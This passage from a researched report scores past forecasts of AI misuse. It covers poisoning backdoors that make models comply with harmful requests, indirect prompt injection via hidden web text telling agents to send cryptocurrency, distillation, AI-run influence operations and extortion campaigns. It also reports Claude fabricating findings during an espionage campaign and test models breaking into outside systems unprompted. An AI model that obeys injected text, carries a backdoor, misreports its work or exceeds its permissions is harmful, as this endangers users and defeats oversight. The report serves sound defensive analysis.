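The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, it would have taken about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

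Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that shapes how a finished model behaves. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the developer has more text to check while the attacker's task stays about the same.

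The finding makes the 2018 scenario look more plausible, but Souly and colleagues note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models later receive, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters. Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and more elaborate backdoors might need more documents.

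### Copying and stealing models

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Someone who steals them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it. In an early leak, in March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs so that it learns to answer in the same way. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when a competitor collects the outputs in breach of the owner's terms.

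The 2018 report's scenario falls somewhere between the two. Its heading refers to extracting a system's "capabilities", but in the description the attacker works out the system's parameters from its inputs and outputs. The 2026 accusations fit the heading. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why a company might struggle to tell these accounts from busy customers' accounts.

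In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses, as *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported. By September, it had named seven laboratories based in China and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The increase in these figures doesn't establish a trend, because they cover different groups of companies, they may overlap, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the practice.

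Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime's industry institute. He calls distillation a standard industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His reply defends distillation but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

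American agencies have since made accusations of their own. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency and others, and notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much Chinese AI has benefited from distillation. That remains the main uncertainty. There is good evidence of attempts to copy models by querying them on a large scale, and of the three attacks in the 2018 report, this is the one that has most clearly occurred. Anthropic argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, in which case the harm could extend well beyond its own sales.

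### Why prompt injection became the central problem

Attacks in 2018 usually targeted classifiers, which label images or files. A language model can act on the text it receives, and it receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as a single sequence of tokens. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to work on. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this weakness comes with the ability that makes such models useful, which is following instructions in ordinary language.

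Simon Willison, a programmer, used the name "prompt injection" in a blog post of 12 September 2022. The security company Preamble also described the problem in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The typical attacker was then a user typing into an application. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through a web page or message. A related weakness is that users can get around a model's safeguards with their own requests.

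In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is "very possible" prompt injection will never be eliminated. In SQL injection, a database mistakes text typed by a website visitor for a command. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to give priority to certain instructions, marking outside text as data, or scanning for suspicious wording.

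His remedy is to limit what a deceived model can do. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. While an assistant reads email from a stranger, it should have no more power than the stranger has. Willison's similar test is that an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents theft by that route, but may make the agent much less useful.

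David C also wrote that if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, a wave of breaches may follow, similar to the one caused by SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The forecast is hard to score because "may" is not on the probability yardstick and he gave no date.

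The cases of the past two years are consistent with the early part of such a wave, but they don't establish one:

- In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let an outsider extract private company data by sending an email. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.
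- In July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces all four to one shared flaw. The targets included Claude for Chrome, which operates a web browser, and the memory that an agent keeps. These were demonstrations and had no victims.
- The same month, the security company Zscaler reported real websites with hidden text designed to make visiting AI agents send cryptocurrency, as Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes.

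The Zscaler case is the most important of the three for judging forecasts, because the attacker was trying to steal from strangers. The hidden text on a website proves that someone tried, but it doesn't show whether any agent paid. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which suggests that they expect to profit from them.

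The economic argument of Apruzzese and colleagues helps explain why criminals would take up prompt injection after ignoring the stop-sign attack. Prompt injection requires only writing, with no gradients or access to the model. The reward has also grown, because an attacker who fools an agent can get it to spend its owner's money rather than just produce a wrong label. Brundage and colleagues were therefore right about the general direction, but they did not list the weakness that now worries specialists most.

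### How experts rank the threats now

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a widely used list of attacks on AI, sorted by type but not ranked. For systems that classify and predict, its March 2025 taxonomy keeps the concerns of the 2010s: evasion (including adversarial examples), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative AI, it has separate headings for supply-chain attacks (including poisoning), direct attacks through the user's prompt, and indirect prompt injection.

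The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation known as OWASP, does rank them. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August, with contributions from hundreds of specialists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by a company that sells security testing, compares it with the 2025 edition:

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
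|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs or overloading a service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (convincing but wrong output) | 9 | 7 |
| Exposure of hidden context, formerly leakage of the developer's instructions | 7 | 8 |
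| Weaknesses in the databases a model searches | 8 | 9 |
| Improper handling of a model's output | 5 | 10 |

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. It determines how much damage a successful prompt injection can do, though it isn't itself an attack, so its rise fits David C's advice to limit a model's powers. Poisoning fell one place in the first edition published after Souly and colleagues showed that it was easier than people had thought. Specialists may have doubted that the result would apply to real products, or they may have become more worried about agents. Model extraction has no entry of its own. OWASP treats model cloning as one possible result of unbounded consumption, which rose the most places on the list, mainly because of cost.

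The 2026 edition of OWASP's ranking is the first to compare expert opinion with recorded incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The two rankings were consistent on disclosure of sensitive information but not on prompt injection, which the experts put first. Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone.

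Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean cases reach a public database. This could be true, but the count would also be low if criminals had seldom tried. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that defences are working. On that reasoning, any count, high or low, would confirm prompt injection's top ranking, so incident data could never correct it. Figures on blocked attempts would help show which explanation is right. The type of database may also keep the count low, since a catalogue of software flaws is better suited to a bug in one product than to a weakness that every language model shares.

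Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Experts voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, the widest gap in the list. It often needs no attacker, because a model can confidently state something false and a person or another program may then act on it. The security specialists who vote spend their careers thinking about adversaries, so they may underrate failures that happen without one.

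## Warnings about AI and elections, from GPT-2 to 2026

Brundage and colleagues thought in 2018 that people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. In February 2019 OpenAI acted on that fear by publishing only a small version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with paragraphs of fluent text. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam.

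### The model OpenAI held back

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that the general reaction to GPT-2 was amazement and concern, but that academics who worked on language were largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions over the following nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each size before the next. In August OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the largest. No such use turned up, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

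By then OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company knew of nobody who had done it, and it admitted it could not see everything. Its partners had found some grounds for concern. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next-largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

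OpenAI also built a detector that detected about 95% of the largest model's output, and warned that this was too low for the detector to be used alone. To use invented figures, if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts were synthetic, it would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would then be human-written.

Nine quiet months with a model that often lost coherence are weak evidence about later models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became "more reliable and coherent", but gave no probability or date. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed practice at handling risky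 research before the stakes rose.

### How cheap text was supposed to change propaganda

The fullest statement of the forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, came out in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. It drew on a 2021 workshop of experts in AI, disinformation and policy. It covers how language models would change who runs influence operations (covert or deceptive attempts to sway an audience's opinions), how those operators behave and what they publish.

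Goldstein and colleagues argued that language models could lower the cost of propaganda, which needs writers who know the target's language and culture. Russia's best-known operation of 2016 employed offices full of them. If a model does most of the writing, more groups can afford a campaign, and firms that sell influence can take on more work. Existing campaigns can also grow and test more versions of each message. Goldstein and colleagues expected some new behaviour as well, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time.

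Goldstein and colleagues also expected the content to improve. Clumsy idioms reveal foreign propagandists, and pasting the same text into hundreds of accounts lets investigators link those accounts. A model can write fluently and word every post differently, so its output should be more persuasive and harder to detect. But they noted that a propagandist still has to get the text in front of people, and they did not predict that it would change the result of any election.

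Public warnings were less careful. For its *Global Risks Report 2024*, the World Economic Forum asked 1,490 experts to rate the severity of various risks. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first over a two-year horizon, and the report tied the danger to AI and the many elections due in that period. They ranked first again in 2025. The January 2026 edition ranks them second over two years, behind geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and the like as weapons), and fourth over ten years. The experts rated severity and gave no probabilities, so their ratings can't be given a Brier score. The category also includes falsehoods produced without AI, and its rank can fall just because respondents have become more worried about trade wars.

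### What happened in 2024

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 American presidential race "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'". In the best-known fake, New Hampshire voters received a call in January from an imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. Biden still won the state's primary as a write-in candidate. The American Prospect (2026) judges that such fakes had limited impact and that the feared "AI apocalypse" never arrived.

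For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every item in the magazine WIRED's worldwide database of political AI use. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some candidates had used AI to translate speeches, for instance, and Venezuelan journalists had used artificial presenters to avoid arrest. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that making the same fake without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that the supply of fakes had never limited misinformation, since people who want to believe a claim will accept crude evidence for it.

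The cost comparison is persuasive for a single video but less so for bulk text, which was what people feared from GPT-2. The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. In September it reported 16 viral AI fakes from the British general election and 11 from the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that any of these had measurably changed a result, and it reached the same conclusion about the American election in November. It also saw signs of other harm, including voters who were unsure whether genuine material was real.

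Meta and OpenAI reported similar findings for 2024. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations, and that none of the election-related ones had built a lasting audience. Both companies had an interest in reporting little harm, and Meta's percentage covers only posts that fact-checkers examined. But independent academics had reached much the same conclusion.

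### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Campaigns became more willing to use AI the following year. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how Andrew Cuomo, who lost the New York mayoral race to Zohran Mamdani, posted and then deleted a deepfake ad that attacked Mamdani with racist stereotypes. In Utah, the lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of false results that appeared before polls closed. Experts quoted in the article expected far more of this kind of content in the midterms.

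The warnings were right about the quantity. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count to at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put the spending at $137 million by mid-October. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reported that the $137 million was spent on 220 ads, and that spending on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000.

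Some of that growth must come from better counting. The project finds ads through news stories, disclaimers and its own monitoring, and journalists were paying much more attention in 2026. The dollar figure also measures what campaigns spent on the ads, and most of that money would have gone on air time with or without AI. Still, an increase of more than two thousand times is too large for these factors to explain fully, and the project considers its total an undercount.

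Many of the ads were not meant to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads in which a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles appeared as Batman and a candidate for governor of California fought as a gladiator. Both candidates lost. Other ads were closer to what people had feared. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm made a lifelike AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, speaking to the camera. PolitiFact found that an outside group made six more AI ads mocking him. A study reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

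Talarico won. After heavy Republican losses, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the party's strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The election result can't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters. Talarico might have won by more without them, and a party having a bad year will lose many races whatever ads it runs. His win does disprove the fear that a heavily deepfaked candidate could not survive.

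*AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) predicted that one political side would do most of the campaigning with AI. By mid-October 2026, Republican groups accounted for about 80% of the AI ads that Wesleyan had found. The prediction was correct about advertising, but it also covered other uses of AI, including fundraising and organising, for which there is no comparable count.

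### Covert operations

Influence operations are a better test of Goldstein and colleagues' predictions than campaign ads, because the people behind them hide their involvement. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven made-up reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some legitimate outlets published them. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to try to influence American debates about AI.

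Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the most detail. It covers nine influence operations that used Claude and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six.

| Operation | Use of AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts written to look like ordinary citizens' opinions | One |
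| French advertising agency with clients on several sides | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Istanbul technology firm targeting Malaysia | A system to run about 1,000 fake accounts and profile voters in all 222 constituencies | Two |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Imitation of a real activist in live conversations | Two |
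| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas and messages in six languages | Three |
| One man in rural Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories for video streams | Three |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-written UN testimony and files on critics | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts for a local radio station | Four |
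| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles and broadcast captions, including false claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 election | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to live television |

The 2023 paper's predictions about who would run influence operations have held up well. Commercial firms ran two of the nine operations alongside their other business, and one man in Bangladesh did the work of a small newsroom. The most disturbing case in the table, the cloned activist, fits the prediction about one-to-one conversation. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then talk politics with his contacts inside Iran, who seem not to have known it wasn't him.

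The prediction that propaganda would be harder to discover has held up less well. Several operators told the model to remove signs of machine writing. But the French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, and all 70 sites shared a hosting setup, so varying the wording would not have done much to hide them.

Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The operations with the widest reach already had a radio station or a television channel, so AI removed the work of writing but made it no easier to find an audience. The scale's categories describe how far content travelled, not whether anyone believed it. The Bangladeshi videos were rated Three because they appeared on several platforms, though Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience. Anthropic also cannot see what an operation does with text after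 it leaves Claude.

### Can a chatbot change a voter's mind?

Unlike election results, experiments can isolate the effect of a message. Goldstein and other colleagues tested their own forecast in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). They showed 8,221 Americans either real covert propaganda, articles on the same theses by OpenAI's GPT-3, or nothing. Among people who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the thesis, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles. GPT-3, an old model, was therefore almost as persuasive as professional propagandists and much cheaper.

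Conversation seems to persuade voters better than an article. Two months before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two presidential candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the measured effect of video ads in earlier presidential races. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

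*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a model persuasive, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The successful models filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

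These results fit poorly with the older forecasts. The 2018 report and much of the commentary since described AI that would exploit each person's weaknesses. In these experiments, effective AI persuasion relied more on persistent argument with many statistics, some of them wrong. Training a model to persuade also works on small open-weight models, so groups that could never build a frontier model could do it.

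A large effect in a study can still disappear in an election. Study participants are paid for their attention, while most voters ignore political messages, and the people who would agree to argue with a campaign's chatbot are probably those who already like the candidate. People can also move along a preference scale without changing their vote, for example from 10 to 14, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. Effects also fade over time, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, roughly 40% of the shift remained after a month.

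In a hypothetical election where 2 in every 100 voters talk to a chatbot, and it changes the votes of 4 in every 100 of those, it wins over 8 voters in 10,000. If 40% of them stay persuaded until polling day, about 3 are left. A rival with an equally good chatbot would cancel most of those. Three in 10,000 would have been enough to decide Florida in 2000, so the effect isn't always negligible, but few elections are that close.

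Field evidence supports the same conclusion. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 experiments with real campaigns and estimated that contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, estimated that a chatbot could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. They added that traditional methods are still much easier to scale, because it is hard to get voters to talk to a chatbot.

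### Were the warnings overstated?

On the evidence so far, anyone who predicted that AI fakes would decide the 2024 elections was wrong. Defenders of the warnings have several answers, some better than others.

The effects of AI fakes on elections are hard to see. Fakes circulate in private messages, fluent synthetic text leaves no trace, and no one can rerun an election without them. Counting fakes may also miss some of the damage. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt genuine material. That harm is plausible, and the Turing researchers saw hints of it. But the original warning was of a flood, which ought to be visible, and an effect small enough to stay hidden would be less like what people forecast.

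Another answer is that the warnings worked. Within weeks of the false Biden call, American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and AI companies blocked many requests for pictures of candidates. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm will look exaggerated afterwards. The midterms offer a rough check on this argument, because several of the defences had weakened by then. Gross (2025) reported that the Trump administration and the social media platforms had cut back election cybersecurity and content moderation. In the weeks before the vote, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, could still get chatbots to produce fake election images. AI advertising grew enormously under these conditions, but there is still no sign that it decided the result. The case that the warnings worked is stronger for covert operations, several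 of which Anthropic stopped before they found an audience.

The last answer is that the forecast was early. The R Street Institute, a think tank, conceded that AI's impact in 2024 fell far short of the fears, but thought 2026 "could be the year" its harmful effects were fully felt. This looks right about the volume of AI content, since the tools of 2019 could not swamp anything and campaigns were spending nine figures on AI ads by 2026. But the predicted influence over voters has now failed to appear in two American elections, and because the forecast has no deadline, its supporters can always point to the next one.

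Warnings about AI and elections would become much more convincing if voters started turning to AI themselves, because no one would then need to find an audience for its output. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. But about 40% of voters in a survey reported by Xinhua had received election details through an AI search summary, whether or not they wanted one. Researchers found that chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. One Republican strategist told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," and consultants in both parties are studying how to shape AI answers about their candidates.

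## The UK cyber centre's assessments of 2024 and 2025

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gave both probabilities and deadlines when it forecast how AI would change hacking, unlike most people who warned about AI and elections. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years, which have now passed. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. It covers the period to the end of either 2026 or 2027, depending on whether "to 2027" includes the year itself.

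### How the analysts worked

A team called NCSC Assessment wrote both documents. It answers to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose probability yardstick it uses for every judgement. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the second document, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. Access to secret material gives these analysts an advantage over outside forecasters, because they may know what foreign spies are already trying. But the documents give readers the conclusions without the evidence, and neither includes a confidence rating for its judgements.

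The 2024 analysts assumed that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years their assessment covered. They defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as autonomous systems that learn to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. They warned that a breakthrough could greatly affect the development of malware and of attacks on zero-days (flaws for which no fix exists).

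This assumption makes the whole assessment a conditional forecast. If such a system had arrived in 2025, failing to predict its effects would not have counted as an error. None had arrived by January 2026, so the judgements can be scored as they stand. The assumption still misled readers about what to watch for, because steady improvement in ordinary commercial models was enough to change how criminals worked. The 2025 assessment dropped the assumption and said instead that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means 55% to 75%.

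### Expected gains by type of attacker

The 2024 assessment includes a table of how much uplift AI would give three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. Reconnaissance is research on the target, and social engineering is manipulating people into giving up access or information. Lateral movement is spreading from the first computer to others on the network, and exfiltration is taking data out. The analysts' scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant. "Plain" in the table therefore ranks above "moderate".

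| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Plain |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Plain | Plain | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
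| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Plain | Plain | Plain |

The analysts expected AI to help most with deceiving people and sorting through data. They expected it to help least with technical work inside a network, because they thought an AI system would need to be trained on good examples of malware and exploits before it could write code that evaded security software, and few attackers had enough examples. They saw a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states did. Everyone else would mainly use public models for simpler jobs, such as writing phishing emails without spelling mistakes.

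This reasoning has not held up well, because criminals didn't need their own stores of malware. AI companies had already trained general-purpose models to write and debug code. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly within the NCSC's two-year period. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the study, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common use of AI was for offensive tools such as malware, found in 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560. The 2024 table had put tools close to the bottom for organised criminals.

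The study can't refute the table by itself, because it counts what people used AI for, while the table estimates how much they gained from it. Anthropic also selected the accounts because they had broken its rules on cyber misuse, so the sample may be missing people who used Claude only to deceive victims.

### What attackers have done with AI

The first reports after the 2024 assessment fitted it well. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that were using language models for research, translation and simple coding. The two companies had seen no new kinds of attack. In January 2025 Google's threat analysts similarly concluded that its Gemini models had made attackers more productive without giving them new abilities.

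The situation changed in the second half of 2025. In August Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude to automate much of an extortion campaign. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* reports that the attacker stole data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and demanded between about $75,000 and more than $500,000 from each. Claude helped with the research and the theft, analysed the stolen financial records to set the demands, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic's report also described a seller who offered AI-written ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write it without AI.

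In November 2025 Google described malware that consults a language model while it runs, and said that Russian military hackers had used one such program against Ukraine. Within days, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more ambitious operation, which the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers directed Claude at about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

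Several security specialists doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that companies normally share so that others can look for the same intruders and check the story. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that other users could not. Other critics pointed out that the hackers had used ordinary, freely available tools, and that hackers have automated their work for decades.

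The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret in any case. In a hypothetical campaign where a program sends 995 routine commands and a person makes five decisions about which systems to enter and what to steal, the program does 99.5% of the steps but makes none of the most important choices. The criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust the percentage, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened. Later cases also make a high degree of automation easier to believe.

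Many of those cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, describes the main ones:

- A group whose activity, according to Anthropic, is consistent with public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. When security products recognised its malware, the group used Claude to change the code and tried again. A system did this automatically until the malware went undetected, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).
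- Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters turned one stolen credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, or around one a minute.
- A Chinese-speaking group attacked about 50 organisations and used AI to search for flaws in network equipment. It found "more than a dozen possible zero-day findings" in a single month. Two of its members were undergraduates.
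- Russian-speaking criminals used a form of prompt injection to obtain access keys from an AI vendor's test system. They then went after roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to do so failed.

None of these intrusions relied on a new technique. The hackers mostly used stolen credentials and devices without current security updates, but they finished some breaches in two to three hours and attacked dozens of victims at once. Anthropic was describing unusual cases, so its report does not support CyberScoop's general conclusion that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The company also found that none of the hackers had used its strongest models. The cases therefore show what people did with Anthropic's weaker models while its safeguards were running, and may understate what they could do with better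 ones.

The first strong evidence from outside the AI companies came in November 2026, when the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software built for authorised security testing that lets AI agents carry out attacks. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC found that the programs worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly, but were easy to detect. It did not publish the number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown.

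Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, with no malicious user directing them. Neither NCSC assessment covered intrusions without a human attacker, so these incidents don't count for or against the assessments' judgements.

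### Scoring the 2024 assessment

The table covers the main judgements that used a yardstick term. The horizon is January 2026 unless the analysts gave another.

| Judgement in January 2024 | Yardstick range | Horizon | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | 95% or more | January 2026 | Extortion of 17 organisations; the NCSC's own review of 2024 | Came true, by an unknown amount |
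| AI will almost certainly make reconnaissance and social engineering more effective, more efficient and harder to detect | 95% or more | January 2026 | AI did much of the research on targets in the 2025 campaigns | Came true for efficiency; detection unproven |
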